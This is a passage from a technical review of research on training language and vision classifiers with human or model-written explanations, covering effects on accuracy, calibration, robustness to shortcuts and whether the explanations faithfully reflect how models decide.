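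The test input also included the explanations, so most of these gains show that a classifier does better when it can read an explanation, not that training on explanations would improve a classifier that has none at test time.

### Eighteen tasks with the explanation first

Zhu and colleagues tested model-written explanations on 18 datasets, including mathematics, common-sense questions, NLI and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples. The researchers kept an explanation only if it led to the right answer, allowing up to ten attempts per example. They trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to write the explanation and then the answer, and another to write only the answer. At test time, each model answered every question ten times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

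Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, including by 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Accuracy also rose on both parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions.

The count of 11 includes some very small losses, such as a drop of 0.2 points in accuracy on CR, a set of product reviews. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. When the researchers searched for better training settings for both models, the loss on QQP shrank to 4.7 points, so about half of it came from the original settings. The gain on GSM8K did not change.

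Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They took the share of the ten attempts that agreed with the final answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 0.95 but 60% are right, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.55 and 50% are right. The error is 0.5 · 0.35 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.20, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

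The model trained with explanations was better calibrated than the answer-only model on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with explanations. The untrained model, given a few examples in its prompt, had an average error of 0.122 without explanations and 0.105 with them. Training on answers alone made the model badly overconfident, and training with explanations largely prevented this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can always reduce its loss on a short answer by becoming more confident, but is less able to do so on a long explanation.

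Across the 18 tasks, changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model assigns nearly 100% confidence to almost every answer, its calibration error is roughly the share of answers it gets wrong. A large rise in accuracy then also lowers the calibration error.

### Does difficulty explain the pattern?

Zhu and colleagues think that task difficulty drives both changes, with explanations helping on hard tasks and distracting the model on easy ones. They tried three measures of difficulty:

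| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with the gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of GPT-3.5's explanations | 0.001 |
| Length of the untrained LLaMA-2's explanations | 0.706 |
| Low accuracy of the answer-only model | 0.930 |

The third measure gives a rule for predicting the gain:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 · accuracy of the answer-only model

The plus sign in the published equation must be a misprint, since it would predict gains of over 100 points on easy tasks. With a minus sign, the equation predicts a gain of about 51 points on a task where the answer-only model scores 20%, and no gain where it scores about 84%.

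The correlation of 0.930 overstates the evidence for this account. The gain is the new accuracy minus the answer-only accuracy, so the answer-only accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison. A task with a low starting score also has more room to improve. Using the length of LLaMA-2's explanations instead avoids this problem and still shows a clear relationship. But the length of GPT-3.5's explanations shows none, although Zhu and colleagues had found that this length agreed well with an established measure of difficulty on seven of the datasets. They suspect that GPT-3.5 had been trained on similar mathematics questions, which affected how much it wrote.

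A simpler possible reason for the largest gains is that writing an explanation lets the model record intermediate results. A word problem often needs several calculations, and the answer-only model has to produce the final number without writing any of them down. Judging whether a review is positive requires no such steps.

The losses seem to come from the content of the explanations. On three tasks, including QQP, Zhu and colleagues replaced each explanation with a meaningless sequence of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of the answer-only model, so neither the extra length nor the unusual format had caused the losses. They did not run this test on mathematics.

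They then examined 100 questions that only the answer-only model had answered correctly. In 75 cases, the explanation was wrong or missed the point. For example, one news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The model's explanation discussed the company's decisions, and its answer was "business", but the correct label was "science and technology". In another 23 cases, the explanation just restated the question. Only two explanations reached a conclusion that differed from the answer given.

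The researchers retested six datasets with three other student models, and with explanations from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and found the same basic pattern. All the students were small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A stronger student might write fewer wrong explanations and lose less accuracy.

### A control made of random words

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) report much more consistent gains in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, also from model-written explanations. They trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for three qualities: naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They used six collections of conversations, which made 18 combinations of quality and collection, each with 10,000 training and 5,000 test examples.

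To create the training data, three language models scored each conversation on each quality and explained their scores. Each model responded to four prompts, so every conversation had 12 scores and 12 explanations per quality. The researchers averaged the scores, and one of the models merged the explanations into a single text. A typical explanation might be that a conversation scored low on naturalness because its phrasing was repetitive.

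The explanation-trained models had a lower test loss on the scores in all 18 settings. The improvement was slightly less consistent on other measures. For naturalness on CoQA, a collection of question-and-answer conversations, the mean squared error was 0.0211 with and without explanations, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.0888 to 0.0945 with explanations. The models trained on scores alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the explanation-trained models remained stable.

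Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words, using a mixture of all six collections:

- Random dictionary words helped little, and on some collections the model did no better than one trained on scores alone.
- Random words drawn from the real explanations consistently helped.
- Random words drawn from explanations with the same score helped somewhat more.
- The real explanations helped most.

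Words picked at random from all the explanations also improved the ratings, even though they do not explain why a particular conversation deserves its score. Part of the original gain therefore did not come from the reasons in the explanations. Shah and colleagues think the extra words act as regularisation, making it harder for the model to memorise the training scores. Another possibility is that each score has less influence on training when it is one token among many, which would also slow overfitting. More careful tuning of the score-only model might then produce some of the same benefit.

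Comparing explanations with no explanations therefore cannot show that the content of the explanations mattered. They need to be compared with meaningless text of similar length and vocabulary, and in this study the real explanations did better than such text. However, even random words carried some information when they came from explanations with the same score, since words such as "repetitive" and "robotic" suggest a low rating for naturalness. The advantage of the real explanations over those words is the better measure of what coherent reasoning added.

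Rajani and colleagues reported no such control for the small gains BERT made when trained with human-written explanations. Many CoS-E explanations make no sense, so regularisation is a plausible cause of those gains too.

A further limitation of the study by Shah and colleagues is that the same teacher models produced both the scores and the explanations. An explanation may therefore show how those models rate conversations but nothing about the conversations' quality. A student trained on it will then match the teachers' scores more closely, including their mistakes. The student was Mistral-7B, and one of the three teachers was a version of the same model.

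Human ratings could settle the matter, and the researchers had them for 500 conversations on which two experts agreed completely. Explanation-trained models had lower errors on this set in nearly every comparison. But for naturalness, all the fine-tuned models had squared errors between 0.0117 and 0.0254, lower than the 0.0310 of the averaged scores they were trained to imitate. A model can sometimes be more accurate than the scores it was trained on, but such a wide gap raises the possibility that the errors were measured against those averaged scores instead of the experts' ratings.

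## When explanations improve generalisation

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on data much like their training data, where learning from explanations usually made little difference. The larger hope was that explanations would help on unfamiliar data, where shortcuts stop working. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, began with the more basic question of what an explanation can add to what a model already has.

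### Targets, inputs and priors

They distinguish three roles. An explanation is a target when the model learns to write it, as T5 did. It is an input when the model reads it before answering, as BERT did with GPT's explanations. It is a prior when it influences which of the many models that fit the labels training will favour, as a penalty on gradients does. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise:

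p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(θ) · Σ_Z p(Y | X, Z, θ) · p(Z | X)

X stands for the inputs, Y for what the model should produce and Z for any extra text it reads. Explanations are part of Y when used as targets and are Z when used as inputs. When used as a prior, they change p(θ), the prior distribution over the model's parameters.

The same information can often play more than one role. Suppose a student is fitting a line through the origin to some points, and a teacher knows the right slope. The teacher can provide this information as a target, by adding a made-up point that pulls the line towards that slope, or as a prior, by saying beforehand which slopes are likely. The student can end up with the same line either way.

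Whatever role an explanation plays, it helps only if it contains information that the model has not learned and cannot infer. For example, one e-SNLI hypothesis mentions a blonde baby, and the worker justified the label "neutral" by writing "Not all babies are blonde," which a pretrained language model has probably already learned.

### A task that needs explanations

Nobody knows exactly what a pretrained model knows, so Hase and Bansal invented a task whose rules no model could have seen. Here is a shortened version of one input:

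962 1 80 80 34 40 27 27 17 17 17 53

The number 962 refers to a hidden rule with two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The 1 after it selects the first pair. The label is 1 if the sequence has more 80s than 40s. This sequence has two 80s and one 40, so its label is 1. If the second number were 2, the label would depend on the 17s and 27s instead. The explanation is the list "962, 80, 40, 17, 27".

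The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 hidden rules, so ten sequences shared each rule. For each new sequence, a retriever looked for useful explanations among those of the training sequences, and a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, read them together with the sequence:

p(y | x) = Σ_e p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Here p(e | x) is the retriever's score for explanation e, and p(y | x, e) is the classifier's prediction given x and e. The model never received a sequence's own explanation, which would not exist for new data.

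Accuracy was about 62% without explanations and above 98% with them. It stayed above 90% when the researchers added noise to the explanations or split each one into two halves that the model had to combine. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations gave only 87.11%. When there were only a few hidden rules, however, the model learned them from the labels alone.

Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations can steer a model away from a shortcut. The irrelevant pair always gave the same answer as the relevant pair in the training data, but only half the time in the test data. Accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by predicting 1 whenever either pair pointed to it. Explanations that listed only the relevant pair did not help, even when the irrelevant pair was no longer a reliable clue in training. The model probably treated the two numbers in the explanation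 as more of the sequence, whereas a person would read them as an instruction.

From these experiments, Hase and Bansal drew six preconditions for success:

1. The model can infer something relevant from the explanation and the input that it could not infer as well from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links explanations to the new examples they apply to. Without the index number (962 in the example), accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
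3. Explanations written for some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts training.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

Conditions 1 and 4 matter however explanations are used, while the others mainly concern retrieval.

The same method produced no significant gain on any of three real datasets. The task in TACRED and SemEval is to determine how two marked phrases in a sentence are related, for example whether they name a married couple.

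| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% |

More labels helped more. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 TACRED examples without explanations raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

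Hase and Bansal could not tell which precondition had failed. TACRED and SemEval are weak tests because they had only 169 and 203 explanations. e-SNLI had over half a million, but an explanation about blonde babies helps little with a sentence pair about a man sweeping the ground, so the third precondition may well be the one that failed. e-SNLI's explanations might still help a model that learns from them in another way.

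### Highlights and unfamiliar data

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* reports that explanations improve generalisation. The researchers used the explanations as a prior on BERT's attention. Their loss resembles the one described earlier for hate speech detection, except that the words an explanation points to get equal target attention weights that sum to 1. Supervising three of the twelve attention heads in the last layer worked best. They trained on all of SNLI and averaged the results over 25 runs.

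| Test data | Ordinary BERT | With attention supervision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, matched set | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched set | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

The gain on HANS, a set of pairs on which shortcuts based on sentence structure fail, is the largest but also the least certain, because it is not significant after correcting for testing several datasets. The ANLI scores are no better than guessing among three labels, so they are little evidence on whether explanations help. The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are small but reliable, and they are about twice as large on the hard pairs and on MultiNLI as on ordinary SNLI pairs. The original e-SNLI models, by contrast,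 did not improve on MultiNLI.

As a control, the researchers moved the target shares to random words in the same sentence. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT on SNLI, the hard pairs and MultiNLI, so the gains depended on which words the annotators had chosen. Supervising all twelve heads also increased the share of the last layer's attention that went to the premise and the separator after it, from 23% in ordinary BERT to 51%. This probably explains the larger gain on pairs that a model cannot get right from the hypothesis alone.

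A better model left less to gain. With DeBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

The same study also tested a version of LIREx, a pipeline of several models that writes an explanation for each possible label. It raised accuracy on SNLI by 1.02 points but lowered it on MultiNLI by 0.85, which shows that a method can score higher on an ordinary test while generalising worse.

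Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found a sharper contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data in *ER-TEST*. They compared 18 ways of training a model to rely on highlighted words, combining three measures of which words the model relies on with six ways of comparing those measures with the highlights. They trained the models on short film reviews or e-SNLI, then tested them on other datasets without further training. The scores are accuracy for the reviews and F1 for NLI.

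| Trained on | Tested on | Labels only | Best version with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Short film reviews | 94.22 | 94.92 |
| Short film reviews | Amazon product reviews | 90.72 | 92.18 |
| Short film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.07 | 94.75 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 89.83 | 96.67 |
| e-SNLI | e-SNLI | 76.18 | 79.11 |
| e-SNLI | MultiNLI | 46.15 | 55.26 |

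Joshi and colleagues report no significant gain on the data the models were trained for, but significant gains on the unseen datasets.

The table overstates the method's benefit because each score in the last column is the best of 18 versions. One version scored only 74.67% on the long film reviews. The model trained on labels alone also varied widely there, with a standard deviation of 6.79 points over three runs, so the seven-point gain could be partly due to chance. On MultiNLI, the starting score of 46.15 is far below the 72% accuracy of ordinary BERT in the attention study. The measures differ, but highlights may have helped more because the model was weak to begin with.

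Joshi and colleagues then replaced the human highlights with marks on every word in two ready-made lists of sentiment words. In one matched comparison, accuracy on the long film reviews was 95.83% with the lists and 95.50% with the human highlights. For sentiment, the benefit may therefore come more from a general hint that words such as "awful" matter than from an annotator's reasons in a particular review. The lists did worse on artificial tests of specific skills, such as coping with typing errors, where only one version trained with them failed less often than the ordinary model.

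A few highlights were sometimes enough. When the researchers used highlights for 5% of the training reviews, chosen with the help of the ordinary model's importance scores, accuracy on the long film reviews was 96.50%. With a random 5% it was 92.39%, and with a random 15% it was 86.22%, lower than with no highlights. Adding highlights should not reduce accuracy this much, which again suggests that the results are very noisy.

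An experiment with pictures shows the effect of training size more clearly. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained image classifiers to distinguish between drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. Highlights marked a corner or a curve of the head. They tested the classifiers on plain triangles and circles, which a model should recognise if it has learned to classify by head shape. Highlights raised accuracy from 58.7% to 77.2% with 50 training images, and from 84.6% to 91.6% with 1,000.

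The method also mattered. The gradient penalty from 2017 reached only 61.6% with 50 images, and with 1,000 it did worse than ordinary training. Tao and Shokri argue that a highlight term in the loss can pull the model in a different direction from the label term. Their method alternates between the two, and the highlight step adjusts only one extra layer of the network. The intended rule here was simple and the highlights were exact, which is rarely true of text.

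### Little data or a lot

The same question arises for written explanations. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to write a label followed by an explanation. (This is a different Ross from the author of the gradient penalty.) They varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 for SNLI and from 1,000 to about 7,600 for common-sense questions.

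The test data included ordinary pairs and pairs that contain a misleading clue. For example, an SNLI pair that contains "sleeping" but is not a contradiction is hard for a model that relies on that word to predict contradiction. The table shows the results for BART-large, one of the larger models, with 1,000 training examples. In the last column, each training example had an explanation written for a different example.

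| Test data | Labels only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| SNLI pairs with a misleading clue | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 73.68% | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |

The gains are modest, and the set of pairs with a misleading clue has only 333 examples. But the differences between real and shuffled explanations are all in the same direction, so the content of the explanations seems to matter.

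With more training data, explanations usually stopped helping or made results worse. Learning to write explanations from large training sets made most models less accurate on the hard SNLI pairs, although not BART-large. The T5 models gave mixed results, and explanations lowered their accuracy on HANS at every training size. Most improvements on the hard common-sense questions were about the size of the margin of error.

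Ross and colleagues also found that larger models within a family tended to gain more or lose less. They do not explain why more data turns the benefit into harm. A model trained on few examples may not have learned reliable clues from the labels, so extra information about the task helps it. With 100,000 labels, it would already have learned a great deal, and writing explanations would compete for its capacity.

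The kind of explanation also mattered. If a common-sense question is where to get a dog and the answer is a pet store, one can explain that pet stores sell animals or explain why a park and a rug are wrong. With 1,000 training examples, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. The second kind is longer, but accuracy still fell when both kinds were limited to the same maximum length.

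### Planted shortcuts

Natural shortcuts vary in strength, and nobody has a complete list of them. Ludan, Meng and colleagues therefore created their own in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023). They selected 1,000 training examples so that an irrelevant feature matched the label perfectly. In one version, all the offensive posts were long and all the harmless ones were short. Other versions used features such as a present-tense verb or a plural noun. The test data did not have these patterns.

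They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. Ross and colleagues had put the label first, but in this order the explanation could affect the answer. The table shows accuracy with labels only, then with explanations.

| Dataset | No planted shortcut | Planted shortcut, average |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (entailment or not) | 91.6% → 89.2% | 71.4% → 84.4% |
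| CREAK (true and false claims) | 84.2% → 85.0% | 69.1% → 79.1% |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 79.0% → 75.0% | 67.9% → 70.4% |
| ComVE (which sentence makes sense) | 97.0% → 95.6% | 91.9% → 91.7% |

Explanations helped most where the shortcut had hurt performance most. On ComVE, the ordinary model had hardly learned to use the planted features, so there was little to correct. Without a planted shortcut, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets.

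When Ludan and colleagues varied how strongly one planted feature in e-SNLI correlated with the label, explanations began to help only once the correlation exceeded about 0.8. Many natural clues in ordinary datasets are weaker than that, which may be one reason explanations help much less there than when the shortcut is perfect.

Model size also mattered here. Averaged over all the datasets and planted shortcuts, explanations raised accuracy by 6.85 points for the largest GPT-3 model and by 1.78 for the smallest, which had 2.7 billion parameters. Without a planted shortcut, explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest model and by 1.75 for the largest. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor explanations, which mislead them when they choose the label.

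They also paired each training example with an explanation from another example with the same label. On e-SNLI and CREAK, these irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by an average of 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. So about a quarter of the gain did not depend on the explanation fitting the example, a result similar to the earlier one with random words. This fraction is rough because the paper gives two different accuracies, 76.0% and 85.8%, for what appears to be the same model trained on labels with the same planted feature. In the study by Ross and colleagues, shuffled explanations did harm, but their training data had no planted shortcut for the explanations to distract the model from.

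Explanations written mostly by a language model also helped. Ludan and colleagues started with ten human-written explanations and had GPT-3 write the rest, given the correct labels. The average gain on e-SNLI was 10.1 points with these explanations and 13.1 with human ones. On CREAK, the gains were 8.3 and 10.0 points.

### Tasks absent from training

A harder test of generalisation is a task that the model has not been trained on. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, published in October 2025, covers 34 Chinese datasets and 11 kinds of task, such as detecting a writer's stance. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial language model made by Tencent, generated the 252,507 explanations and was given the correct label for nearly every example. The researchers then filtered the explanations with rules and corrected some by hand.

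The one training method that consistently beat labels alone calculates separate losses for labels and explanations:

L = average loss per label token + average loss per explanation token

If a label has one token and its explanation has 50, a single average over all 51 gives the label about 2% of the weight. Averaging the label and explanation separately gives the label half. The weight α in the first e-SNLI models was meant to correct the same imbalance. At test time, the model gives the label without writing an explanation first.

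For each test, the researchers trained Qwen1.5 models on every kind of task except the one being tested. The table shows the models' scores after training on labels alone and after training on labels and explanations. For comparison, it also includes a much larger model that had none of this training.

| Unseen task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion, no extra training |
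|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 → 39.4 | 80.8 → 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Stance detection | 44.5 → 51.0 | 87.0 → 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 → 41.1 | 52.4 → 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6 → 44.2 | 72.6 → 73.1 | 84.6 |

Explanations helped in every case, but the average gain shrank from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers emphasise that this model rivals one ten times its size. Most of that result came from training on the labels, which had already put it ahead of the larger model on reading comprehension.

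The smallest model gained most, whereas the larger models gained most in the two studies of shortcuts. One likely reason is that a small model here could learn from Hunyuan-turbo's explanations without writing a good one before answering. The larger models also had less to learn from Hunyuan-turbo. The study did not test human-written or shuffled explanations, so the gains may reflect Hunyuan-turbo's knowledge more than the value of explanations in general. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the half-point gains of the 7-billion-parameter model unreliable.

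### Where to expect a gain

Training on explanations is most likely to produce a large gain when there are about a thousand training examples or fewer, and when those examples contain a strong shortcut that will be missing from the data the model is later used on. A model that must write an explanation before answering should also be large enough to write a good one. A small model can benefit if it only learns from explanations during training, provided the long explanations do not outweigh the labels in the loss.

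When labels are plentiful and the test data resembles the training data, the expected gain from explanations is close to zero, and training a model to write them may make it slightly worse. The main exception is the attention study, which used half a million examples and still found an improvement, though of less than one point on SNLI and MultiNLI.

These conditions are hard to apply in practice because developers often do not know how strong the shortcuts in their data are. A random test split cannot reveal these shortcuts, and it would also have hidden most of the benefit that Joshi and colleagues found. Anyone deciding whether to use explanations therefore needs test data from another source.

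## Whether trained explanations show how a model decides

Training on explanations might be worthwhile even where it does nothing for accuracy or generalisation, because people could read a model's explanation to learn how it reached its answer. The argument has four steps:

1. People give good reasons for labels.
2. A model trained on those reasons learns to produce similar ones.
3. If a model's explanation resembles a person's, the model chose its label for the reasons in the explanation.
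4. The explanations therefore show people how the model decides.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. The error rate in a sample of e-SNLI's explanations was under 10%, and raters judged 90% of the largest T5 model's explanations to be good. The claim that a human-like explanation reflects the model's own reasons is weaker, since the people who wrote the training examples knew nothing about the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote the WT5 researchers' warning that their model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

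### What people preferred

Strout, Zhang and Mooney tested whether human highlights improve a model's explanations in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* They trained two networks on 1,800 film reviews. Both gave each sentence a weight and classified the review from the weighted sum of its sentences. One learned its weights from human highlights, so a sentence's weight was the estimated probability that a person would highlight it. The other learned its weights from the labels alone.

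Crowd workers saw two copies of each test review, each showing the three sentences that one network had weighted most, and chose the copy whose sentences better supported the classification. They preferred the highlight-trained network's sentences for 43.47% of the 166 reviews and the other network's for 20.48%, while 36.14% were ties. For one negative review, the highlight-trained network gave the most weight to a sentence complaining that the jokes were obvious and fell flat, while the other network gave the most weight to a sentence describing the plot.

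The result is good evidence that training on highlights makes explanations more plausible, but no evidence that they are faithful, because the workers learned nothing about how either network behaved. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

The workers also saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When both were wrong, the highlight-trained network tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other network picked more sentences that supported the right one. The published accuracies imply only about nine such reviews, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a person checking the highlight-trained network would be less likely to notice its mistakes. But its explanations might also be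 more faithful, because the sentences supporting the wrong label may have caused its error.

### What an extractor can hide

In the extractor and predictor design, the predictor receives only the text that the extractor selects. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) calls its version faithful for this reason. The selection shows which text the predictor used, but not how the predictor used it to reach a decision.

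Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of a review that praises a book holder but complains about its price and clamps. If the extractor selects only the word "nice", the predictor will answer "positive". The main decision is how to weigh the praise against the complaints. The extractor makes that decision, and the selected word doesn't show how.

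The extractor can also encode the label in its selection. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how an extractor could select a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones. A predictor trained with this extractor can learn the code and label the texts correctly without reading any evidence. The paper proposes adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the extractor when this network succeeds, which encourages the extractor to select the real evidence.

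Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of such codes in working models. They trained a classifier to predict a model's label from the positions of the selected words alone. With the design by Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right for 69.1% of film reviews, against 50% by chance, and for 41.4% of news articles, against 25%. On Evidence Inference it did no better than chance. The positions often carry information about the label, then, but this does not prove that the predictor uses it. The pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as evidence appearing in different places in negative and positive reviews.

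Training on human highlights should make punctuation codes less likely, because people rarely highlight a comma. But it could make extractors more likely to highlight words that hide the real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. An extractor trained to imitate people might treat the review as negative because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews. It would then select "disappointed", because a person would highlight that word. The predictor would answer "negative", and readers would not suspect that "Iran" had mattered.

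This example is hypothetical, but the positions of the human highlights in e-SNLI do carry information about the label, because the annotation rules tied the two together. An extractor trained on these highlights can pass that information to the predictor.

### Contradictions and omissions

ERASER's deletion scores do not work on written explanations, but one alternative is to check whether a model contradicts itself. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) ran this check on the explain-first attention model from the original e-SNLI study.

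The researchers first turned each of the model's explanations into a contradictory one by removing "not" or by moving its content into a template for another label. A second network then wrote a new hypothesis that might lead the model to give the contradictory explanation for the same premise. Finally, they ran the model on the new hypothesis and checked whether it gave that explanation.

In one case, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and explained that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis was only that he is outside, it predicted contradiction and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

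The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests that about 443 of the 540 pairs are valid. A manual search found no contradictions, so people using the model might not notice the problem.

Camburu and colleagues point out that a contradiction can mean that an explanation is unfaithful or that the model's reasoning is faulty. This model predicts its label from the explanation alone, so its false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong label. Faulty reasoning is therefore more likely here, and the explanation helped to reveal it. The explanation does not show why the network generated the false statement.

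Another test can reveal omissions, like the unmentioned "greyish" in the example of the man sweeping. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) applied it to four kinds of T5 model trained on e-SNLI, inserting words until the label changed. One model labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When "suit" became "blue suit", the label changed to contradiction, but the new explanation, that a man is not a tall person, did not mention "blue".

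The researchers found such an omission for 31% to 37% of the test pairs, depending on the model. They tried many insertions for each pair and counted the pair if even one produced an omission, so these figures are not an overall rate of unfaithfulness. An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to something else. Even so, omissions like this should be rare if human-like explanations reliably gave the model's reasons.

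### Predicting the model's output

If an explanation shows how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and colleagues tested this on four ways of training T5 to explain its answers. Their leakage-adjusted score measures how much an explanation improves a second model's guesses about T5's output. The table shows the scores in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

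| Source of the explanations | SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| One model, explaining without its label | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| One model, explaining its label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Two models, explanation first | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Two models, an explanation for each possible label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

The best method gives the classifier an argument for every possible label, and the classifier then picks a label. Its explanations score close to human ones. The single model that generates explanations without conditioning on its label has negative scores because its explanations often mislead the observer.

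On SNLI, explanations from all four methods shared about as many words and phrases with human ones, with BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.9, but their adjusted scores ranged from −15.83 to 6.74. Similarity to human wording was therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation made the model's output easier to predict.

The observer was another T5 model, which may use hints that people would miss. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 examples, their scores for individual examples correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29). A high score also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since it can help people predict a label without describing how the model chose it.

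### The link between labels and explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues provide some evidence for the opposing view. They tested T5 models that write a label and then an explanation, to see whether the two are connected inside the model.

The first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input. Labels and explanations failed at about the same level of noise, whereas one might have survived longer if they came from unrelated processes. For a question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept giving the right answer and a sensible explanation as the noise increased, until both turned into nonsense at the same step.

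The second test used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the label. Hiding these words and retraining the model worsened its explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation also reduced label accuracy.

These results rule out a complete separation between labels and explanations, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Enough noise will ruin any output of a network, and a label and a made-up justification for it would often depend on the same words. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the link between labels and explanations as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

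None of these tests can show a model's reasoning directly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes this point about the usual method of changing the input and seeing whether the prediction changes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* reports that two recent faithfulness measures often differ substantially in which explanations they rate most faithful.

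### Plausible explanations as an aid to review

Some researchers defend plausible explanations on other grounds. *Rationalization* (2017) proposes that an AI system should explain its actions as a person would if they were in control. The explanation need not describe the real decision process, but it should give some insight into what the system is doing and be easier for non-experts to understand. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a model on people's explanations of moves in the video game *Frogger*. Participants preferred the model's detailed explanations when they wanted a stable picture of how the computer player behaved.

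The defence is most convincing when a reviewer can check the evidence. Suppose a model classifies a trial article as showing that a drug lowered blood pressure, and highlights a sentence as evidence. A doctor can judge whether the sentence supports that conclusion without knowing how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a design for this purpose. The model predicts a label from the full text, and a selector then looks for a passage from which the same model predicts the same label. The passage is presented as evidence for the label, with no claim that the model used only that text.

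This kind of review can catch a wrong label but will not reveal a shortcut that happens to give the right one. A convincing explanation may also persuade the reviewer to accept a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg consider training for plausibility an ethical issue because the system learns to justify its decision to a user who wants to understand it.

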